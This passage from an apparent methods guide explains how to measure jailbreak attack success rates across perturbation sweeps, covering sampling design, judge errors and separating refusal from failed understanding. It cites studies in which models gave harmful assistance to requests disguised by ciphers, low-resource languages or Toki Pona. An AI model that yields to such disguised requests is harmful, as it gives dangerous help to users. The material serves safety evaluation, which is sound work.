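The researchers checked whether chance or input length could explain the shift. To test for chance, they repeated the comparison for 15 of the settings with a clear shift. The result stayed within 0.05 of its first value in 14 settings and moved by 0.08 in the other. Length was a possible cause because an image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens to the input, so they also replaced the image with neutral text of the same token length. The text did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings. In the other 4, it moved the criterion about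 as far as the image did or further, so length could be the cause there.

The study labelled refusals but did not grade whether the other answers were harmful, so a 32-point fall in refusals is an upper limit on the rise in harmful assistance. It also used only open models and one main judge. A sweep of image noise should still include a blank or clean image at level 0. If level 0 is text alone and level 1 adds a slightly noisy image, the first step mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of adding an image.

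### Repeated answers and new requests

A tester who can collect 2,000 answers at one perturbation level could send 2,000 requests once each or 200 requests ten times each. The second plan usually takes less work, because someone has to write, perturb and check every new request. But it gives less information about how the model treats harmful requests in general, because ten answers to the same request tend to resemble one another.

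If the ASR is *p*, and each of *n* requests gets *K* answers, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right].$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same request. It's 0 if every request has the same chance of getting harmful assistance and 1 if each request either always gets it or never does. The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which repeating requests increases the variance compared with the same number of independent answers.

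With an ASR of 18% and *ρ* set to 0.5 for illustration, one answer to each of 200 requests gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Ten answers to each request would lower it to 2.0, and even an unlimited number would lower it only to 1.9. One answer to each of 2,000 requests would give 0.9. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which collected eight answers per prompt from each model, also notes that extra answers reduce the noise from generation but not the variation between prompts.

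The loss can be large in real data. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to only 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The paper states that its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects still kept their direction under a better analysis.

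Rewordings cause the same problem as repeats. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which reduced 670 judged answers to 52 units in one of its tests. A tester can handle this by drawing whole requests at random from the set, with replacement, and keeping every answer to each one at every level. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the result each time shows how much it varies. Drawing whole requests preserves the pairing between levels and the correlation between repeats.

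It also helps to state what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Those counts support an estimate per prompt. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

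Repeats are still worth having. They separate the requests that always break from those that only sometimes do, and if the tester's claim concerns only the 200 requests in the set, they can settle it. When the aim is an average over a wider population of requests, survey statisticians use a rule for balancing the costs:

$$K\approx\sqrt{\frac{C}{a}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

where *C* is the cost of adding a request and *a* the cost of one more answer. If a new request costs nine times as much as an answer and *ρ* is 0.5, three answers per request is about right.

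### Random seeds and temperature

To pick each token of an answer, a model gives every possible token a score *s*, and the probability of choosing token *i* is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

*T* is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at 0 the model always chooses that token. The *random seed* is the number that initializes the random draw, so changing it produces a different sample under the same settings.

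Larsen ran each of the 876 requests at four temperatures with five seeds, which gave 20 answers per request and model, and had a judge label each one as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single randomly chosen answer differed from the majority label over all 20 for about 7.5% of requests (7.6% in the paper's discussion section). When the majority was taken over only the five answers at the same temperature, a single answer differed from it for 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

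These percentages describe individual requests, so they don't mean that a single-shot ASR is off by 7.5 points. An answer to a request the model usually refuses can offset a refusal of one it usually helps with. The true error per request is probably a little higher than reported, because each single response was also counted in the majority it was compared with. Larsen used plain requests, but in a sweep the disagreement is likely to be worst on the steep part of the curve, where more requests are borderline.

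Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the output fully repeatable. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Some of the remaining variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

A bigger drawback is that people may not use the model at temperature 0. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. A short test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found uniformly strong safety scores with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, and its estimates kept shifting as the researchers added samples. It makes sense to run the sweep at the temperature the deployed model will use, hold it constant across levels and spread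 the repeats over several seeds.

### When nothing goes wrong

At low levels a model may refuse every harmful request, and an ASR of 0% is easy to overread. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful assistance in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

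Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. If none of 105 requests fails, the failure rate could still be about 2.9%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 requests without a failure.

The requests have to be independent for this to work. Running 15 requests at seven levels also produces 105 answers, but if a request refused at one level tends to be refused at the others, those answers provide little more information than 15 would. Fifteen results with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

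Kaur instead calculates how often a test would find no failures in an unsafe model. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 299 requests will find none less than 5% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 requests for the same assurance. With AdvBench's 520 requests, a test of a model with that 0.1% rate would find no failures 59% of the time.

Comparing two small rates takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% (80% power) requires about 3,700 prompts for each model, using separate samples and a one-sided test. A sweep of 200 requests can't detect differences that small at its lower levels. It can show the jump from 4% to 18% in the invented example, but the 8 failures at level 2 are compatible with a true rate from 1.7% to 7.7%, so the model might already have crossed the 5% threshold there.

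### Deciding when to stop

A tester doesn't have to fix the number of answers in advance. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping once the result is significant produces too many false alarms. Sequential Bayesian testing avoids this problem because its probabilities depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the tester's rule for stopping.

The simplest version starts by treating every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *r* cases of harmful assistance in *n* answers, the updated belief about the rate is a Beta(1 + *r*, 1 + *n* − *r*) distribution, which narrows as answers come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a more elaborate model of the same kind, with separate estimates for each item and for the group. The software stops when the credible interval, the range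 that contains the rate with a stated probability, is narrow enough. The default probability is 97%, and the paper's tests used a target width of 5 percentage points.

Under the simple Beta version, that rule would stop after 68 refusals in a row, but would need about 1,900 answers if the rate were near 50%. Stopping after so few refusals is risky in safety testing, where one success in a hundred may matter, so Pilditch's software multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. With the observed rate as the estimate, the rule would then stop after 348 refusals in a row instead of 68.

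In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned answers per item, the software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of those trials had a rate below 1%, so they didn't test the software's extra caution at such low rates, which Pilditch tested separately. The intervals can also miss the true value more often than they should. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

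Evaluators can also use Bayesian updating to choose which request to try next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a separate Beta distribution for each prompt and pick the prompt whose next answer should most reduce uncertainty about the overall result. On a test of conversational answers, this method needed less than half as many answers as cycling through the prompts in order.

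On 100 harmful requests sent to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the method saved nothing when counting the requests that the model refused more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of them almost every time, and confirming such a high rate took many answers per request. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84%.

Both methods can break the pairing in a sweep. If the rule stops level 6 after 60 requests and level 3 after 200, the two levels no longer cover the same set. The tester can avoid this by putting the requests in random order, running each one at every level before moving to the next, and stopping only between requests. Kher and colleagues take a similar precaution when comparing two systems: they always give both the same prompt. In a simulation with a small budget, their method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through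 the prompts in order.

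## Scoring the answers at each level

The invented sweep of 200 requests sorted answers into refusals, harmful assistance and "neither". A real sweep needs finer categories because the answers in "neither" have very different causes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to give the harmful help |
| Safe alternative | The model offers harmless help on the same subject, such as tips for spotting a scam instead of a script for one |
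| Partial harmful assistance | The model gives some usable help, perhaps with gaps or warnings |
| Full harmful assistance | The model gives all or nearly all of the help requested |
| Answer to a different task | The model misreads the request, or translates or corrects the text instead of acting on it |
| Nonsense | The output has no recoverable meaning |
| Blocked or empty output | A filter stops the exchange, or the model returns nothing |

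The ASR counts both kinds of harmful assistance. Of the other five outcomes, only refusals and safe alternatives are evidence that the model handled the request safely. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, explicitly gives no credit for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent or irrelevant. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instead instructs its judge to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. Both rules give the same ASR, but the more lenient one can make a model look safer as its answers degrade.

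Blocked output needs its own category partly because the judge can be blocked too. In *RedVox* (2026), a moderation filter stopped the judge from scoring about 300 of more than 62,000 items. These were spread evenly over models and languages, so they had little effect on the results. In a sweep, blocked items might cluster at the levels with the most harmful answers, and dropping them would then understate the peak rate of harmful answers.

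### What merging does to the curve

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, ran a sweep on spoken harmful requests. They added meaningless invented words to the recordings, up to half the original length, and tested nine models in 15 language settings. Their judge labelled each answer as refusal, harmful assistance or "deflection", which covers off-topic answers. The last column below combines harmful assistance and deflection as non-refusals.

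| Invented words added | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful assistance | All non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 5.4% | 18.4% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 72.1% | 7.6% | 20.3% | 27.9% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 11.9% | 22.5% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 63.4% | 11.9% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

Harmful assistance rises by about 6 percentage points and non-refusals by about 13, so merging the two labels roughly doubles the apparent effect. Merging them also changes the shape of the trend for one model, Voxtral. Its non-refusals climb at every step, from 55% to 75%, while its harmful assistance rises from 48% to 55%, falls to 50%, and returns to 55%.

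Merging other categories also distorts the curve. Counting safe alternatives as successes raises it wherever the model tends to redirect people instead of refusing. Counting blocked outputs as refusals credits the model with blocks made by a filter. Merging partial with full assistance can hide a change from vague hints to complete answers, because the total may stay level. Merging nonsense with answers to a different task hides whether the model could still read the text, which matters for measuring task recovery.

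Leaving a category out of the denominator is another kind of merger. If the tester in the invented sweep dropped every "neither" answer, the peak would move from 35% at level 4 to 63% at level 5, and level 6 would show 56% instead of 5%. Real data can shift almost as much. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) checks Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful prompts in ten languages. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked none of the English answers invalid but 94 of the 311 Swahili ones. In Swahili, 41% of all answers were unsafe, or 59% of the valid ones. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found only 71 invalid answers in Swahili, so the choice of judge affects the denominator too.

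### Weighting answers by severity

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) sent 3,312 test prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and graded each answer as full refusal, partial leak, majority leak or full compliance. The binary attack success rate, which counted only full compliance, was 22.6%. A severity-weighted rate, which gave the four grades weights of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, was 52.7%.

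Using these weights assumes that the four grades are equally spaced, so three partial leaks count as much as one complete answer. That is doubtful if the missing part of a set of instructions is what makes them work. The result is also sensitive to the weights. In the paper's breakdown, about 42% of all answers were majority leaks and 7% were partial leaks. Weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would give about 36%. A binary ASR that counted majority leaks as successes would give about 64%, so most of the gap between the two published figures comes from the placement of the binary cut-off.

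A weighted rate also can't be read as a share of requests. A value of 30% could mean that 30% of requests got everything they asked for, or that 90% got a partial leak. It's better to plot the share of answers in each grade at every level. A weighted line can be added if needed, with its weights stated.

### Three evaluators and eight attacks

The October 2026 study *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how far a choice of scoring method can move an ASR. It ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted a success whenever an answer contained no listed refusal phrase. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. The third evaluator, the model Qwen3-30B, followed a written rubric: it decided whether the answer was a refusal, then rated how specific and how convincing it was, each from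 1 to 5. With *r* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where *s* is specificity and *c* is convincingness. Anything above 0.5 counted as a success, so ratings of 3 and 4 passed and two 3s did not.

Attacks that translated the requests into low-resource languages (those with little training data) scored 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. They ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the rubric. For one model, Vicuna, the researchers read the 50 answers that had been passed to the classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no harmful help.

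An attack built on fictional scenarios scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with the rubric, so the rubric isn't just a stricter test. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy on this task against human labels. The three methods also chose differently among the several answers to each request, which may explain some of the gap. Under the rubric, the judge counts an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. That is fine for an ASR, but a refusal curve drawn from the same labels would count all those back-translations as refusals.

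### When the judge's errors draw the curve

A judge can miss harmful answers or label other answers harmful. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful (a different quantity from the *d′* of signal detection theory). Its *specificity* is the share of other answers that it labels not harmful. In a single test, either kind of error makes the measured rate of harmful answers wrong. In a sweep where the error rates are the same at every level, the errors compress the curve and raise its lowest possible value, but the levels keep their order.

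If the judge's error rates change with the perturbation level, the measured attack success rate (ASR) can change even when the true ASR doesn't. In this invented example, the true ASR is 2% at every level and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, but the judge mistakes strange answers for harmful ones more often as the level rises.

| Level | Specificity | Observed ASR | Corrected with level 0 error rates |
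|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 98% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 85% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The tester would report a 5% threshold between levels 1 and 2, although the model behaves identically at every level. A judge that misses more harmful answers at higher levels would instead hide a real rise.

There is some evidence that automated judges are less reliable when queries have been transformed. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on four models' answers to risky Chinese queries, both plain and transformed. They compared the judges' labels with reference labels that a panel of models produced and experts spot-checked. Disagreement was higher for the transformed queries in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and topic.

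Much of that increase could occur even if the judges' error rates stayed the same. About 2% of answers to plain queries were unsafe, compared with 20% for transformed queries, and most of the judges were much worse at catching unsafe answers than at passing safe ones. On the transformed queries, Qwen3Guard missed 55% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. (These figures count its "disputed" verdicts as safe. Counting them as unsafe gives 40% and 15%.) A judge with the 55% and 7% error rates on both sets would disagree with the reference labels about 8% of the time on plain queries and 16% on transformed ones. More tellingly, two of the 21 transformations lowered the share of unsafe answers caught by all seven judges.

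Ceccatelli and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 180 answers. Agreement was 88% for requests in one language, 83% with 10% invented words and 77% for mixtures of two non-English languages, where the annotators also disagreed with each other most. With 45 answers per condition, these differences are uncertain, and the check didn't cover the 30% and 50% levels. The researchers point out that the disagreements rarely involved refusals. But most of the disagreements were about whether an answer was off-topic or harmful, and ASR depends on that distinction.

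*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of model judges. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five attack methods. Labels ranged from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and up to 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

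In the "coin flip" study, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score, so the result doesn't describe a judge's accuracy over a whole sweep. The labels also measured willingness to comply, so useless instructions could count as harmful. The study is good evidence that accuracy on doubtful answers varies with the attack and the model, and doubtful answers are probably more common at the higher levels of a sweep.

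Repeated attempts make false alarms more common. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and the tester counts a request as broken when any of ten answers is flagged, nearly 10% of requests will appear to break even if all ten answers are harmless.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If θ is the true ASR, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity, the judge will label this share of answers harmful:

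$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and labels 7% of answers harmful, the corrected ASR is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%. Out of 200 answers, the judge would flag 14, and about 10 of those would be false alarms. This judge would also flag 5% of the answers from a model that never gave harmful assistance, which is enough to reach a 5% threshold.

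When the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction for a different task, sets such results to zero. The correction also can't help when the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents handling transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any.

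The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where *n* is the number of answers judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. With 200 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error of the 2.4% is 3.3 percentage points, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9%. Nearly all the uncertainty that comes from the human labels concerns specificity. At this low rate, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work would have people label about nine harmless answers for every harmful one.

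### Human labels at every level

The correction still works if the share of harmful answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, as it will in any sweep that detects an effect. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on harmful and harmless answers in both. In the last column of the invented table, where this assumption fails, the correction removes the error at level 0 but leaves a false curve almost intact.

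Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data when comparing two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and the small denominator in the formula magnified the mismatch. A judge's error rates can also differ between two levels of a sweep.

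Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the rate in a sample labelled by people, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's scores on that sample and on the full test. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

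For a sweep, people should label a random sample of answers at each level, including answers the judge passed as harmless. Otherwise the tester can't estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed. Sampling equal numbers from each of the judge's labels, as Ceccatelli and colleagues did, finds rare outcomes with less labelling, but the tester then has to reweight the results to match how often the judge gave each label. The labellers should see the original request in plain form so they can recognise an answer to a different task, but they shouldn't know which level an answer came from.

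With one answer to each of 200 requests, it may be simplest to have people label every answer, without a model judge. If the true rate at a level is 2.4%, the standard error is then about 1.1 percentage points, a third of the corrected judge's with the same number of human labels. A judge is more useful when there are thousands of answers per level. Even then, Lee and colleagues found that its advantage over human labelling is greatest when the true rate is near 50%, well above most safety thresholds.

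## Telling failed refusal from failed understanding

Even if every label is correct, a low ASR at the top of a sweep can mean either that the model understood the requests and refused them or that it didn't understand them. At level 6 of the invented sweep of 200 requests, the ASR was only 5%, mostly because the model no longer understood the requests.

This happens with real models too. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) collected 1,500 answers to unchanged requests and 1,500 for each of six kinds of perturbation. Models gave harmful assistance in 343 of the answers to unchanged requests. Under the three perturbations that models found hardest to read, between 235 and 299 of those 343 cases became failures to understand, and only 34 to 67 became safe responses. A tester who counted only harmful answers would have recorded a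 large improvement in safety.

A model that understands English prompts can fail to understand most prompts in a low-resource language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Qwen3 32B understood 99% of the English prompts and 8% of the Yoruba ones.

Agents that operate a phone have a similar problem. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as a screen asking for payment. AutoGLM 9B and Claude Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action at similar rates, 9.5% and 7.9%, but AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases. When the models did act on the decision in front of them, AutoGLM chose safely 67% of the time and Claude 88%. Tang and colleagues warn that harmlessness that comes from inability may disappear as soon as the model gets better at using the phone.

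### Recovery times conditional harm

Let *R* be the event that the model recovers the task, meaning that it works out what the request asks and treats that as the task to answer. Let *H* be the event that it gives harmful assistance. Then

$$P(H)=P(R)\,P(H\mid R)+P(\text{not }R)\,P(H\mid \text{not }R).$$

A model that hasn't recovered the task can give harmful help only by accident, so the last term is close to zero. That leaves

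$$P(H)\approx P(R)\,P(H\mid R).$$

The ASR is therefore roughly the recovery rate multiplied by the *conditional harm rate*, which is the share of recovered requests that get harmful assistance. These invented figures show how the two can pull in opposite directions:

| Level | Recovery | Conditional harm | Conditional safety | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.8% |
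| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7% |

The ASR peaks at level 2, although the conditional harm rate, which covers only the requests the model understands, rises at every step. From level 2 to level 3, that rate grows by a factor of 1.5, but recovery shrinks by a factor of 1.8, so the ASR, which is the product of the two, falls.

Once the model has recovered a request, it is seven times as likely to help at level 4 as at level 1, even though ASR alone makes it look slightly safer at level 4. If an updated model recovered 90% of the level 4 requests and helped with them at the same rate, the ASR at that level would rise from 7% to 63%.

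The ASR is still the right measure of how often people can get harmful help from the current model. The conditional rate matters for predicting what a more capable model might do and for deciding what to fix.

### Recovery in the IRIS study

In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured recovery alongside ASR, using a method they call IRIS. They adapted 105 harmful tasks from three public collections, keeping only those that still made sense after translation or reformulation. They sent the tasks to six models in several forms, with one answer per task and form at temperature 0. The forms included plain English, a simple cipher and Toki Pona, a constructed language with so few words that translations leave a lot unspecified.

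Their measure of recovery, "operative understanding", requires an answer to identify the harmful task and treat it as the one to respond to. A refusal that shows awareness of the task counts, and so does a safe alternative. An answer that translates the request correctly and then discusses its grammar doesn't count, even though the model has evidently read the request. Blocked and empty outputs count as not recovered and stay in the denominator.

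With plain English requests, every model recovered at least 97.1% of the tasks and had an ASR below 3%. The low ASR is good evidence of safe behaviour, because the models understood nearly all the requests they declined.

To see what happens as an obscure request becomes clearer, the researchers turned the Toki Pona texts back into English in three versions. The first repaired the grammar but kept the ambiguity. The second spelled out who was doing what, and the third put the whole thing as a natural request. None of them could add details that the Toki Pona wording didn't support. Recovery rose in every model:

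| Model | Ambiguous | Roles spelled out | Natural request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 78.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.4% | 75.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.8% | 95.2% | 99.0% |

Between the first and third versions, 178 model-task pairs went from not recovered to recovered, and only 6 went the other way.

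As the requests became clearer, harm rates didn't all move in the same direction. By the decomposition, if a model's recovery rose and its ASR didn't, its conditional harm rate must have fallen. One plausible reason is that clearer wording also makes the harm more obvious. In one published example, the first two versions describe paying an official to get a desired result, and the third calls it bribery. That word makes the task easier to recover and easier to recognise as wrong, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of recovery on harm. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that isolating it would take further controls.

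### Equal attack success rates, unequal recovery

GPT-4o had an ASR of 2.9% both in Toki Pona and under the cipher, or 3 harmful answers out of 105 each time. But it recovered 15.2% of the tasks in Toki Pona and 96.2% under the cipher. Dividing ASR by recovery gives

$$\frac{0.029}{0.152}\approx 19\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.029}{0.962}\approx 3\%.$$

Under the cipher, GPT-4o usually understood the request and declined it. In Toki Pona, 85% of its answers translated the text, analysed its language or did some other task. It gave harmful assistance on about a fifth of the tasks it did understand.

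These conditional rates are rough, mainly because the counts are small. The 19% is 3 out of 16, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 46%, and the 3% is 3 out of 101, with an interval of about 0.6% to 8%. The division also assumes that every harmful answer came from a recovered task. Across the study's main conditions, only 17 of 6,300 answers were harmful without recovery, but if one of the three Toki Pona answers was among them, the 19% would drop to 12.5%.

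The judge counts a bare refusal as recovery when the request is in plain English, but a refusal of a Toki Pona request must also name the task. If GPT-4o understood some of the Toki Pona requests but refused them without naming the task, its true recovery rate was higher than 15.2% and its conditional harm rate was lower than 19%.

High recovery doesn't guarantee safety either. Under another of the study's rewritings, GPT-4o recovered 94.3% of the tasks, nearly as many as under the cipher, but gave harmful assistance on 52.4%, for a conditional rate of about 56%. Every ciphered request to the two Claude models ended in a blocked or empty output. Recovery and ASR were both zero, so the conditional rate is undefined.

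### How far people agreed with the judge

Two people independently labelled all the Toki Pona answers. They agreed on recovery for 74% to 82% of answers, depending on the model. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.29 to 0.63.

The model judge's recovery rates were sometimes higher than those of the two human readers. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge's rate was 72.4%, while the readers' rates were 41.9% and 44.8%. For Qwen3-Max, the judge's rate was 41.0%, while the readers' rates were 24.8% and 6.7%. For both models, the judge's rate of harmful assistance was also higher than the share of answers that at least one reader called harmful.

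GPT-4o's recovery in Toki Pona was 7.6% if both human readers had to agree and 26.7% if either one was enough. Human readers therefore confirmed that recovery was low, but the exact figure depends on the reader. Nobody double-checked the cipher answers or the three English versions this way, and the researchers made all the human labels.

Jiang and colleagues also checked 293 Toki Pona answers that the model judge had labelled as recognising the task but treating it as a language exercise. Both human readers agreed that the model had recognised the task in only 39 of them (13%). Other model judges, or the same one with stricter instructions, agreed in 58% to 79%. A tester who relies on several model judges could therefore be reassured by their agreement on a recovery rate that human readers wouldn't accept.

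### When the model understands both versions

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately from the answer in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, RiskCueBench, has 120 high-risk intents, each written in four versions, plus 160 control prompts. They ran it on 25 models or model services, which they call model groups.

The model receives each prompt twice. In one pass, it answers as it normally would. In the other, it has to state the requested action, its object, the goal, the context and the form of the answer. The researchers' labelling procedure scores this description from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or above counts as recovery.

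The main comparison paired a vague version of an intent with a more specific one, which added details such as a role, a setting or a constraint. The models recovered the intent from both versions in 2,335 of 3,000 pairs. In those 2,335 pairs, refusals fell by 17.5 percentage points with the more specific version (95% interval 6.8 to 30.8). Unsafe cooperation, the study's term for answers that advance the risky goal, rose by 10.7 points. This increase narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, although a separate regression supported it.

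Failed understanding doesn't seem to explain the drop in refusals. Without any check on recovery, the drop over all 3,000 pairs was 16.4 points, nearly the same as with the check. But under the strictest standard, a score of 4 for both versions, only 766 pairs remained and the drop shrank to 6.4 points, with an interval that reached zero. Either models behave more consistently when they recover every detail, or the pairs that meet this standard are unusual, but we can't tell which from the data.

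The prompts are a bigger limitation. Wang and colleagues wrote them as abstract evaluation requests so that they would be safe to publish. One example asks the model to judge whether a request for restricted records should be treated as risky. A model can answer that without helping anyone get the records, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm. The result is better evidence that wording can change a model's response to an intent it has recovered than it is of how much harmful help users could get.

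Wang and colleagues also ran a human audit of 400 records, chosen to include many borderline cases. Two people labelled each record without seeing the existing labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The study's final labels matched the human verdict this often:

| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered or not | 87.1% | 0.74 |
| Recovery score, 0 to 4 | 59.3% | 0.47 |
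| Refusal | 77.3% | 0.57 |
| Unsafe cooperation | 76.5% | 0.53 |
| Overall safety score, 0 to 4 | 40.4% | 0.27 |

Agreement over the whole dataset is probably higher, because borderline cases are the hardest to label. Even so, the yes-or-no recovery label looks much more reliable than the score it is based on. The three model annotators whose labels contributed to the final ones barely agreed on that score, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.25. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the analysis that required a score of exactly 4.

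### Which requests survive the filter

A conditional rate covers only the requests that the model recovered, which can differ between levels. Suppose half the requests are short and half are long, and at every level the model gives harmful assistance on 10% of the short requests it recovers and 50% of the long ones. At level 0 it recovers everything, so the conditional harm rate is 30%. At a high level it recovers 80% of the short requests and 20% of the long ones, and the rate falls to 18%. The rate falls because more of the recovered requests are short, even though the model is no safer on either kind.

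Keeping only the requests that the model recovers at both levels, as Wang and colleagues did with their pairs, removes this error. In the example, both levels would then show 18%. But the result describes only the requests that are easiest to recover, and a long sweep may leave hardly any requests that the model recovers at every level.

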